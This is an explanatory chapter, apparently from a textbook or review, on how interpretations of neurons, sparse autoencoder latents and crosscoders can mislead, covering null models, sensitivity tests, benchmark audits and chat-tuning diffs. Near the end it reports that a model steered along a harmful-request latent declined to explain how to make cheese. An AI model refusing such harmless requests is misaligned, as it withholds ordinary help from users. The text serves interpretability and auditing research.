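To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues collected 624,712 sentences from four datasets: the Quora questions, the Wikipedia passages, a broader sample of Wikipedia and the novels. BERT turned each sentence into a vector of 768 numbers, one per neuron. They then took the ten sentences in a dataset with the highest values for a given neuron. They did the same for random directions, which mix all 768 neurons in random proportions. They also drew sets of ten sentences at random.

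Two annotators judged whether each set contained a pattern, meaning a property that at least three of the ten sentences shared. They knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether the sentences were top-activating or random.

| Origin of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
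| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Sentences drawn at random | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The annotators found patterns less often in the random sentences, so they weren't imagining most of these patterns. But a pattern was no more common for neurons than for random directions, so finding one is almost no evidence that a neuron has a special role. The patterns also changed with the dataset. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four datasets.

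They traced the illusion mainly to the geometry of BERT's vectors. Sentences with similar content lie close together, so the far end of almost any direction is likely to contain a cluster of related sentences. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the cluster at the far end differs from one dataset to the next. Annotators contributed too, since the most generous found 1.6 patterns per direction on average and the strictest found 0.56.

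Some directions did have a consistent meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether the frequency of a word rose or fell steadily as a neuron's activation increased. Within a single dataset, it did so for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, against 1.7% by chance. It did so in all four datasets for only 1.9% of pairs, still far more than chance would produce. The researchers advise testing any interpretation on several datasets.

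The study covered whole-sentence vectors and neurons, so its percentages don't carry over to SAE latents, which training pushes to be more selective. Latents have a milder form of the problem. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), Paulo and Belrose asked people to pick which of five texts did not activate a latent. The other four came from the same tenth of the latent's activation range. Accuracy was 78% when they came from the top tenth and 65% overall, against 20% for guessing. The top examples therefore made these latents look more consistent than they were, but the weaker activations still made some sense.

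### Texts on which a latent stays silent

Even a display that covered a latent's whole range of activations would show only texts that activate it. Suppose a collection contains 400 phishing emails, and a latent fires on 40 of them and on no other texts. Its precision, the share of its activations that fit the label "phishing email", is 100%. Its sensitivity, or recall, is the share of phishing emails that activate it, which is 10%. A company that used this latent as an alarm would miss 360 phishing emails. A researcher could read all 40 activating texts and find nothing wrong, and a latent that fired on all 400 could have the same top examples.

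In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) show how this gap affects the choice of a label. If a neuron fires only on dogs and cats, every image that activates it shows a pet and also an animal, so a person who checks only those images would give both labels a perfect score. Oikarinen and colleagues call this score "recall" because they treat the label as a prediction of the neuron's activity. It corresponds to precision in the phishing example. One remedy is to divide the number of inputs that both activate the neuron and fit the label by the number that do at least one of these. In their example with six images, "pet" then scores 1 and "animal" 0.5. The phishing latent would score 40/400, or 0.1.

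A low score could mean that the latent activates inconsistently or that the label is too broad. For instance, the 40 emails might all imitate banks, in which case a narrower label would fix the problem. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) avoid this ambiguity by leaving out the label. They give a language model 15 short texts that activate the latent, ask it to write 10 similar ones, and count how many of those also activate the latent.

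They applied this to an SAE with about a million latents, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B. Most of the latents they tested did well, but of 1,347 with an auto-interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts and 23 on at most a fifth. The quality of the new texts does not explain these failures, because human judges rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, and gave the same rating to 83% of the real examples.

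Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 for those with a million. Tian and colleagues had to leave out latents that fired too rarely, or that stopped firing when they shortened the texts. This removed 51% of latents from the smaller SAEs and 79% from the larger ones, so the averages describe only the latents that were easiest to test.

### When better reconstruction makes latents less reliable

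Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, studied TopK SAEs, which score every latent and keep only the k highest. They measured sensitivity, which is how often a latent that was active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase. When they enlarged the dictionary from 3,072 to 12,288 latents and raised k from 32 to 128 in SAEs trained on GPT-2, sensitivity fell from 0.650 to 0.585 for rare latents, which they defined as those active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs. It fell less for common latents, from 0.998 to 0.956.

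They then varied the two settings separately. Raising k from 32 to 128 cut the average sensitivity of rare latents from 0.645 to 0.497, while changing the dictionary size made almost no difference. Over the same range of k, the reconstruction error of the largest SAEs fell from 1.35 to 0.89, so a researcher who chose among them by loss would have picked the ones whose rare latents were least sensitive.

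Huang and colleagues attribute the failures to how close the scores are near the cutoff when k is large. The last latents to qualify score only slightly higher than those that just miss, so a small change in wording can reorder them. One rare latent ranked 128th, the last place available, and fell to 155th after the sentence was paraphrased. Latents closest to the cutoff dropped out 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it.

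To try to fix this, they added a training penalty so that a latent active on the original text still ranks above its nearest competitors on the paraphrase. On new texts, this raised the sensitivity of rare latents from 0.467 to 0.555 and reconstruction error only slightly, from 0.880 to 0.888. The penalty had little effect on other models, adding 1.7 percentage points on a Qwen model and subtracting 0.8 on Gemma. A paraphrase can remove the word or construction that a latent tracks, so some of the dropouts may be correct.

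The two studies disagree about the cause of low sensitivity. Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity fell as the dictionary grew and rose slightly when more latents were active at once, and that a latent's frequency hardly mattered. The results may differ because Huang and colleagues averaged the activations over each text before applying the SAE, whereas Tian's team checked whether a latent fired within the text. Nobody can yet safely infer a latent's sensitivity from the design of its SAE, but testing an individual latent takes little work, since Tian's method needs only one request to a language model for the ten new texts.

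## Sparse autoencoder dashboards for random networks and random dictionaries

Tian and colleagues found that a latent can have a high auto-interpretability score even if it fails to activate on many of the texts it should respond to. The score measures how well a label fits a latent, and a label can fit even when the network or the SAE has learned very little. Two groups tested this with null models, one by training SAEs on networks with random weights and the other by keeping part of the SAE random.

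### How a language model scores a label

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Anton Korznikov and colleagues scored 200 random latents from each SAE in four steps:

1. They collected up to 15 of the texts that activated the latent most strongly.
2. They asked a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to write a short label from these texts, such as "math expressions".
3. They assembled 100 test texts. Half activated the latent, at varying strengths, and half were random texts that did not.
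4. They gave the label to a separate GPT-4o-mini, which predicted for each test text whether the latent would fire.

The score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing gives about 0.5. If a latent fires only on the word "file" and is labeled accordingly, the model might correctly classify 49 of the 50 activating texts and 48 of the 50 others, for a score of 0.97.

Other versions change the prediction task. In the original method, which Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023, the model predicts how strongly the latent fires on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. In a cheaper task called fuzzing, the model sees texts with some tokens marked and judges whether the latent fires on those tokens. EleutherAI, a research group that released an open-source scoring program, estimated that labelling and scoring 1.5 million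 GPT-2 latents would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

All these versions compare a label with a latent's activations, but they don't test what the network does with those activations or whether training affected them.

### SAEs trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, took the randomisation test from saliency maps and applied it to SAEs. They used language models from the Pythia family with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on several versions of each model:

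- the ordinary trained model
- a model with random weights, drawn so that each weight matrix kept its original mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input) left in place
- the model as it was before its first training step
- a noise control, in which the trained model received a new random vector every time a token appeared, so that the same word never looked the same twice

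They then sampled 100 latents from each SAE and used Llama 3.1 70B to write the labels and do the fuzzing task. The score was the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct example ranks above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5.

In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The scoring method can therefore detect when there is nothing to label, but at this size it didn't detect the absence of training. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained versions, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. Reconstruction measures showed much the same pattern, with the random versions generally closer to the trained model than to the noise control.

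Heap and colleagues expected the latents to differ in kind, with simpler ones in the random networks. To measure this, they took each latent's top examples and calculated the share pₜ of its total activation that fell on each token t. The entropy of these shares is

H = −Σₜ pₜ log₂ pₜ

A latent that fires only on "file" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. This did separate the trained models from the random ones:

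| Version of the network | Auto-interpretability score in the largest model | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | High | Rises in later layers |
| Random weights | About as high | Usually lower, with no similar rise |
| Noise control | Near chance | High throughout |

Entropy alone is not a useful quality score, because the noise control had high entropy even though its latents meant nothing. Entropy is informative when the auto-interpretability score is also high, since a latent that fires on many different tokens and still fits a short label probably responds to something more general than a single word. Heap and colleagues describe the measure as preliminary and don't claim that it measures abstraction directly.

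### What survives in a random network

A random network still receives real text. Except in the noise control, each token enters as a consistent vector, and the random layers change that vector without necessarily destroying the information in it. Heap and colleagues show this for a single matrix. Suppose an activation x is a mixture of a few active features z, so that x = Dz plus some noise. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

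Wx = (WD)z + W · noise

The same features are active, and only their directions have changed. An SAE trained on Wx can search for the new directions as it would have for the old ones.

Random networks may also create sparse structure. When Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a random two-layer network, SAEs could reconstruct the output from relatively sparse activations even when the input was Gaussian noise. They did not determine which of the two effects explains the results for language models.

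So a high score for a random network can be correct. If a latent fires on the word "file", the label "the word file" is accurate. But it would be a mistake to conclude from the score that the network learned something interesting. Heap and colleagues explicitly don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones.

Others made a similar point in a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* (The title refers to a null test in brain imaging, in which a standard analysis found apparent brain activity in a dead salmon.) One commenter argued that SAEs on random networks still produce latents for single tokens, the easiest kind to label, and noted that all three random-network latents they saw in the study's appendix were of this kind. The thread also cites Leo Gao, who has worked on scaling SAEs. He blamed the evaluation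 method and bet that latents from random networks would be "qualitatively much worse". The entropy results support this reply, but those who make it also concede that the average score doesn't show the difference.

Bricken and colleagues had already run a version of this test in 2023. They shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer model and trained an SAE on the result. Many of its latents fired on single tokens, such as "span", "file" and "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts such as computer code, and the researchers couldn't interpret them sensibly. They concluded that training had created richer structure than the text alone provides. This evidence is informal, because they judged by reading dashboards and knew which network was shuffled. But it shows that reading dashboards can work better when there is a null model to compare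 against.

Bricken and colleagues also suggested checking a latent's effect on the network's output to rule out the text as the source of the latent's meaning. An SAE is trained only on the activations at its own layer, with no information about how the rest of the network uses them. If a latent that fires on Arabic also makes Arabic tokens more likely in the output, that effect must come from the network. An auto-interpretability score based on activations doesn't measure this effect.

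The result was clearer for board games. According to Heap and colleagues, Adam Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that SAEs extracted meaningful structure from chess games much better when the transformer was trained than when it was random. Heap and colleagues think the data explain the difference. A rare word such as "serendipitous" already stands for a concept, so a network that only preserves words will still produce latents that make sense. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare in the same way. Their explanation resembles Yona and Greenfeld's objection to testing saliency maps on single digits. In both cases, the null test is easier to interpret when the inputs don't already contain the answer.

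### Good reconstruction with most of the features missing

Korznikov and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each activation from about 20 of them. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at once, so the settings matched the data exactly. A true feature counted as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

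In the simplest setting, where all features were equally common, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of them, while the three other architectures (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered almost none. In a more realistic setting, where the most common features were about 20,000 times as frequent as the rarest, TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%. All four architectures explained about 71% of the variance in this second setting, so comparing them by explained variance would have given no reason to prefer TopK.

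The frequencies help explain how an SAE can miss so much and still reconstruct well. Korznikov and colleagues spread them evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10⁻⁵·⁵ to 10⁻¹·². On that scale, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all the times a feature is active:

1 − 10^(−4.3 × 0.08) ≈ 0.55

Rare features contribute little to the average error, so learning them does little to improve the training loss. This is a serious weakness in a safety tool, because signs of dangerous behaviour may well be rare in ordinary text.

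The test assumes that features occur independently, which isn't true of language. Korznikov and colleagues therefore repeated it on *SynthSAEBench*, where features are correlated, and averaged the similarity between each true feature and its closest latent. A TopK SAE and a BatchTopK SAE had almost the same explained variance (0.897 and 0.891), but their average similarities were 0.644 and 0.489. TopK's advantage may not matter much in practice, because on real activations its results looked no more distinctive than those of the other architectures.

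### Freezing part of an SAE

For real activations, where the true features are unknown, Korznikov and colleagues built null models of the SAE. They left the language model alone, unlike Heap and colleagues, and restricted what the SAE could learn:

- **Frozen Decoder:** the directions in the dictionary stay at their random starting values. The encoder, which decides when each latent fires, trains normally.
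- **Soft-Frozen Decoder:** the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.
- **Frozen Encoder:** the encoder's weights stay random, while the activation thresholds and the dictionary directions train normally.

The idea for the Soft-Frozen version came from a training curve. In one JumpReLU SAE, explained variance had levelled off at 0.80 after 5% of training, compared with 0.86 at the end. The curve made the SAE look nearly finished at that point, although most of its dictionary directions were still close to where they had started.

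The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents per SAE. Korznikov and colleagues tested reconstruction, auto-interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. For sparse probing, they looked for the latents that best separate texts with some property, such as positive reviews, from texts without it, and trained a probe on the best one or the best five. For causal editing, they replaced some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", for example, and checked whether the model then placed Paris in Japan but still said its people speak French. The editing score averages success at changing the intended fact and at leaving the others unchanged.

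These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 latents active at once, averaged over three training runs:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Probing with five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

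On auto-interpretability, the Soft-Frozen SAE scored 0.87 and the fully trained SAE scored 0.90, based on a single run of each. The frozen SAEs also produced convincing feature dashboards, and the labels for their best latents included "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

The paper's summary compares the best baseline on each measure with the trained SAE. The baseline scored 0.87 against the SAE's 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. The baseline scores for interpretability and editing come from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, and the one for probing comes from the Frozen Decoder. No single baseline matched the trained SAE on all three measures, because the Soft-Frozen Decoder was clearly worse at probing and the Frozen Decoder was much worse at editing.

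### How much of the score comes from learning

The raw scores make the trained SAE look better than it should, because guessing already gives 0.5 for interpretability. The fully trained SAE is 0.40 above chance and the Soft-Frozen one is 0.37 above chance, so the null model accounts for

0.37 / 0.40 ≈ 93%

of the improvement over guessing. The remaining 0.03 is what full training added on this measure. For probing with one latent, the best baseline accounts for 0.19 of the 0.22 above chance, or about 86%. The Soft-Frozen version alone accounts for about 72%.

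The editing score needs the same correction, although it has no obvious guessing rate. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, the average of complete failure at changing the intended fact and complete success at preserving the others. A Frozen Decoder SAE trained on Llama 3 8B explained none of the variance and scored exactly at chance on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. On that model, the editing score barely distinguished a useless SAE from a good one. On Gemma's layer 12, the Frozen Decoder scored 0.554 and the fully trained SAE scored 0.720, so the Frozen Decoder was only about a quarter of the way from 0.5 to the trained score.

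Large dictionaries help explain why random SAEs do well at probing. The procedure picks the best of tens of thousands of latents, and some of them will correlate with almost any property by chance. Someone who browses a dashboard until an interesting page turns up has the same problem.

The statistical results are more mixed than the summary suggests. Korznikov and colleagues compared frozen and fully trained SAEs in 30 combinations of architecture, model and baseline. The fully trained SAE explained significantly more variance in all 30, but was significantly better at probing in only 21 and at editing in only 20. With three runs per version, a real difference could easily fail to reach significance, so the other cases don't show that the two are equal. The trained SAEs were usually better, but often by too little for the score to prove that training had found meaningful features.

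### How random are the frozen SAEs?

The Soft-Frozen Decoder produced the closest match on interpretability, and its dictionary isn't entirely random. A direction w with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start r can be written as

w = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is perpendicular to r and training is free to choose it. The squared lengths are 0.64 and 0.36, so training can determine up to 36% of the direction's squared length.

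That leaves a lot of room to learn. Gemma's activations at this layer have 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. Training can raise the similarity to about 0.6 by pointing u at a real feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of an arbitrary feature having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any latent's starting direction is less than 10⁻³¹⁵. A Soft-Frozen SAE therefore almost certainly can't align closely with a given feature, but the calculation doesn't rule out a partial alignment that is good enough for the tests.

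They also tightened the limit, which answers part of this objection:

| Minimum similarity to the random start | Squared length free to change | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 36% | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 19% | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 10% | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |

Probing and editing scores fell only a little, so they don't depend on the full 36%. The researchers didn't repeat the interpretability test, so the objection could still apply to the comparison between 0.87 and 0.90.

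That comparison also needs care because an auto-interpretability score depends on when a latent fires, which the encoder decides. In both versions with a frozen decoder, the encoder trained normally, so latents can learn to fire on sensible sets of texts even if their dictionary directions are poor. The Frozen Encoder is the stricter null model for this score, and it did considerably worse. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, so its average was at most about 0.79. The good labels on Soft-Frozen latents may therefore reflect real learning in the encoder, but they are not evidence that the dictionary directions are good. Researchers use those directions to change a model's behaviour, by adding them to the model's activations.

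Korznikov and colleagues present the work as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs in general, and the evidence doesn't support a much broader claim. They recommend that anyone proposing a new architecture train all three baselines on the same data, run the same tests on them and report the gap for each measure separately. Each of their SAEs took about 12 hours to train on one A100 processor, so the three baselines would add roughly 36 hours per run.

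### Which measures separate trained SAEs from untrained ones?

Researchers can also catch a bad measure without a null model, by checking whether its score gets worse as the SAE trains. David Chanin found two such measures in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, an audit of SAEBench, the most widely used collection of SAE tests. Spurious Correlation Removal starts with a deliberately biased probe, such as one trained on data where every doctor is male, and measures how much of the bias disappears when the researcher switches off the latents most associated with gender. Targeted Probe Perturbation checks whether switching off the latents for one concept damages the probe for that concept more than the probes for others. When Chanin switched off 500 latents at a time, both scores fell during training, and he recommends against using either measure.

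Chanin also measured how much scores vary when only the evaluation's random seed changes. For an SAE on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, two single-run probing scores based on one latent had to differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The gap between 0.69 and 0.72 in Korznikov's comparison is smaller, though that comparison is somewhat more precise because it averages over three runs. For auto-interpretability the threshold was 0.016, so seed noise probably doesn't explain the gap between 0.87 and 0.90.

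The most reliable measure in the audit was a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of the standard five. Even this measure did not consistently rank SAEs of similar design. Reconstruction error separated them most cleanly, but it may not measure what the researcher wants to know.

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (June 2026), Klotz, Dantas and colleagues proposed two measures that did distinguish trained SAEs from untrained ones. They used the image networks CLIP and DINOv2 and photographs that people had already labelled in detail. One collection contains photographs of birds with labels for 312 attributes, such as a striped belly.

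Their MATCHScore looks for up to three latents that together fire on the images with a given attribute and stay silent on the rest. It scores the match by F₁, which combines precision P and recall R:

F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

The final score is the average over all attributes. Larger dictionaries contain more matches by chance, so Klotz and colleagues also subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size when they compare dictionaries.

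TAPAScore tests those matches on new images. An image generator edits a photograph so that one attribute changes and everything else stays the same, for instance by replacing a bird's solid belly with a striped one. The latents matched to "striped" should switch on and the latents matched to "solid" should switch off:

TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem

Δ_add is the average change for the attribute the edit adds, and Δ_rem is the average change for the attribute it removes. Suppose that in 100 pairs the "striped" latents switch on 60 times and off 5 times, while the "solid" latents switch off 50 times and on 10 times. Then Δ_add is 0.55, Δ_rem is −0.40 and the score is 0.95. Latents that matched the labels by chance would switch on about as often as they switched off, and score about 0.

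Klotz and colleagues compared trained SAEs with two null models, an untrained SAE and random activations. MATCHScore was clearly lower for both null models, and TAPAScore dropped almost to zero. Three existing measures were less dependable. The MonoSemanticity score, which measures how closely the images that activate a latent resemble each other, hardly changed. A measure that uses a trained predictor to relate latents to attributes failed on the bird images but not on a collection of everyday scenes. The third measure, which compares which images are neighbours before and after the SAE processes them, gave the untrained SAE a better score than the trained ones.

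The two new measures can also disagree. As TopK dictionaries grew, their MATCHScore on the birds mostly rose, while their TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. Larger dictionaries contained latents that fitted the labels better but responded less reliably when the attribute itself changed.

An untrained SAE is an easier null model to beat than a Soft-Frozen one, so these results don't show that either measure would pass Korznikov and colleagues' test. Applying the same method to language models would also take a lot of preparation, because someone would have to label the concepts in a large collection of texts and then write pairs of passages that differ in only one concept.

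## A clean histogram produced by the loss function

Researchers also use sparse dictionaries to compare two models. Companies usually make a chatbot by taking a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and training it further on conversations. Model diffing is the search for what this fine-tuning changed inside the model. An auditor with a reliable list of changes could check those changes for harm without examining the whole model, much as programmers review only the edited lines of a program.

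*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the crosscoder, a tool for comparing models. Its latents fell into three distinct groups on a histogram, and one group appeared to contain the concepts the model had learned in fine-tuning. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that, in the models tested, half or more of that group was an artefact of the loss function used to train the crosscoder.

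### One dictionary with two sets of directions

A crosscoder is an SAE that reads the activations of both models on the same text. It gives each latent one strength f for that text but two directions, d_base and d_chat, and rebuilds each model's activations from that model's own directions. Leaving out constant offsets,

x̂_base = Σⱼ fⱼ d_base,ⱼ

x̂_chat = Σⱼ fⱼ d_chat,ⱼ

The loss is the SAE loss with a second model added:

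‖x_base − x̂_base‖² + ‖x_chat − x̂_chat‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ (‖d_base,ⱼ‖ + ‖d_chat,ⱼ‖)

The last term is called an L1 penalty. If a concept exists only in the chat model, its base direction doesn't help to rebuild anything, so the penalty shrinks that direction to zero. The relative norm difference turns this into a score for each latent:

Δ = ½ (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

A latent with no base direction scores 1, one with no chat direction scores 0, and one whose two directions are equally long scores 0.5. Minder and colleagues call a latent "chat-only" if it scores at least 0.9, so its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction.

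Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents formed "three obvious groups". Most were shared, and between four and five thousand were specific to each model. They interpreted the model-specific latents as concepts the model had learned or forgotten during fine-tuning. But they called the work preliminary and reported that most of these latents were not immediately interpretable.

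### Two ways to get a false chat-only latent

Minder and colleagues repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using 73,728 latents. They found 53,569 shared latents, 1,437 base-only latents and 3,176 chat-only latents. They doubted the chat-only group partly because relatively few of its latents were interpretable. They also reasoned that, while a concept missing from the base model should have no base direction, a latent can lose its base direction even when the base model has the concept.

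They call one way this can happen complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has size 1 in the chat model's activations and 0.4 in the base model's, and set f and λ to 1. Giving the latent a base direction of length n costs

(0.4 − n)² + n

On the base side, a perfect reconstruction, with n = 0.4, has a penalty of 0.4. Leaving the direction at zero gives an error of only 0.4² = 0.16, the lowest loss of any length. On the chat side, the best length is 0.5. The latent therefore scores Δ = 1, although the concept is present in the base model at 40% of its strength in the chat model.

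The penalty pulls this hard because it adds the two lengths separately, which keeps the pull on a short base direction constant as that direction approaches zero. The pull would fade if the penalty instead used the length of both directions joined into one long vector, √(‖d_base‖² + ‖d_chat‖²). Lindsey and colleagues chose separate lengths partly because they wanted the crosscoder to reveal model-specific features. In 2025, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues reported in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that the joint version doesn't produce exclusive features. The two outer groups of the histogram therefore depend on a choice in the loss as well as on the models.

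The other problem is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits one shared concept into a chat-only latent and a base-only latent. Suppose both models represent a concept with the same direction, of length 1, and it fires at strength 2. A single shared latent pays a penalty of 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent that fire together pay 2 × (0 + 1) + 2 × (1 + 0) = 4. Both solutions rebuild the activations equally well, so the loss gives training no reason to prefer the correct one. (The truth probe in the next section has a similar weakness.)

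Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only latents whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents fired mainly in different contexts, which suggests that fine-tuning sometimes changes when a model uses an existing concept rather than adding a new one.

### Latent scaling

To test a chat-only latent, Minder and colleagues take its chat direction and find the factor β that makes it fit the base model's activations as well as possible:

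β_base = the β that minimises Σᵢ ‖β f(xᵢ) d_chat − x_base,ᵢ‖²

where i runs over the inputs. This is an ordinary least-squares problem with an exact solution:

β_base = Σᵢ f(xᵢ) (d_chat · x_base,ᵢ) / (‖d_chat‖² Σᵢ f(xᵢ)²)

They calculate β_chat in the same way from the chat model's activations and take the ratio ν = β_base / β_chat. If β_base is 0.9 and β_chat is 1.0, ν is 0.9 and the latent is shared, even if the crosscoder gave it no base direction. If β_base is only 0.05, ν is 0.05 and the latent is specific to the chat model. The ratio is rarely exactly zero, because many features share the same space in a model and their directions overlap.

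The method can also identify the cause of a false label. Minder and colleagues repeat the fit separately on the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base activations and on the error, which is the part the reconstruction leaves out. After complete shrinkage, the concept is in the error, and the error ratio in the example above would be 0.4. After latent decoupling, the concept is in the reconstruction because a base-only latent put it there, and the reconstruction ratio is close to 1. They count a latent as truly chat-specific if its ratio is below 0.2 for the error and below 0.5 for the reconstruction.

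Of the 3,176 chat-only latents, 2,132 (67%) had a ratio above 0.6, which Minder and colleagues treat as a false label. The number that pass depends on the threshold, with both ratios below 0.6 for 982 latents, below 0.4 for 201 and below 0.2 for only 13. The problem did not show up in the reconstruction figures, as the crosscoder explained about 84% of the variance in the base model's activations and 85% in the chat model's. Fitting the factors took about six hours on one H100 processor, compared with ten hours on an A100 to train the crosscoder.

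### Replacing the penalty with BatchTopK

Minder and colleagues recommend replacing the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents. BatchTopK ranks every latent on every input in a batch by f (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖) and keeps the highest-ranked, for an average of k per input. The loss doesn't penalize a selected latent for having a base direction, so nothing pushes a useful base direction to zero. Splitting a concept into two latents now has a disadvantage too, because the pair uses two of the limited places and a shared latent uses only one.

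With k = 100, the new crosscoder had 134 chat-only latents, and just one had a ratio above 0.6. The researchers found the same pattern in other models, including two that had started as chat or reasoning models before further training:

| Fine-tuned model | Fine-tuned-only latents, L1 | False, L1 | Fine-tuned-only latents, BatchTopK | False, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
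| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

BatchTopK put no latents in the group for medicine or reasoning, so those zeros are less impressive than they look. The label is also strict. On Gemma's chat version, 301 BatchTopK latents had both ratios below 0.2, more than twice the number labelled chat-only.

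Latent scaling is still a measure that Minder and colleagues devised themselves, so they also ran a causal test. They took the base model's activation, added the chat directions of a chosen set S of latents, and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model:

x_S = x_base + Σ_{j∈S} fⱼ d_chat,ⱼ

They then measured the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and those of the real chat model. KL divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical, so if the latents in S carry what fine-tuning changed, adding them should lower it.

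The researchers ranked the 3,176 latents with the highest Δ in each crosscoder and compared the top half with the bottom half on 512 conversations. For BatchTopK, the top half closed 50% of the gap near the start of the reply (tokens 2 to 10), and the bottom half closed 6%. For the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half, and sometimes did worse. Ranking the L1 latents by latent scaling instead put the more useful ones in the top half and nearly matched BatchTopK. So the L1 crosscoder contained useful latents, but their position on the histogram didn't show which ones they were.

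Using every latent, both crosscoders closed about 78% of the gap near the start of replies and 59% over full replies. Over full replies, the part of the chat activations that the crosscoders failed to rebuild closed slightly more of the gap than the part they rebuilt. So even a crosscoder with accurate labels leaves out a lot of what fine-tuning changed.

### When the pages looked worse than the plot

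The histogram looked like a discovery, but the individual latents seemed to be noise, so one informal check exposed a fault that another had hidden. Lindsey and colleagues had noticed the same mismatch in Claude. Minder and colleagues later confirmed the impression with auto-interpretability scores, which were clearly lower for the L1 latents most affected by shrinkage and decoupling than for the rest. Most real concepts in a dictionary should make some sense to a reader, so a group of latents that mostly don't suggests a problem.

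The BatchTopK chat-only latents were much easier to interpret. They included several for different kinds of refusal, one for false statements by the user and one for questions about the model's own experiences. When the researchers strengthened a latent for harmful requests and asked how to make cheese, the model at first declined, citing safety precautions. About 40% of the chat-only latents fired mainly on the special markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. A crosscoder trained without those markers could miss such latents. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* had left out Gemma's official chat format because it often broke the base model. Minder and colleagues suggest this omission and a smaller dictionary as reasons that crosscoder had only 265 chat-only latents.

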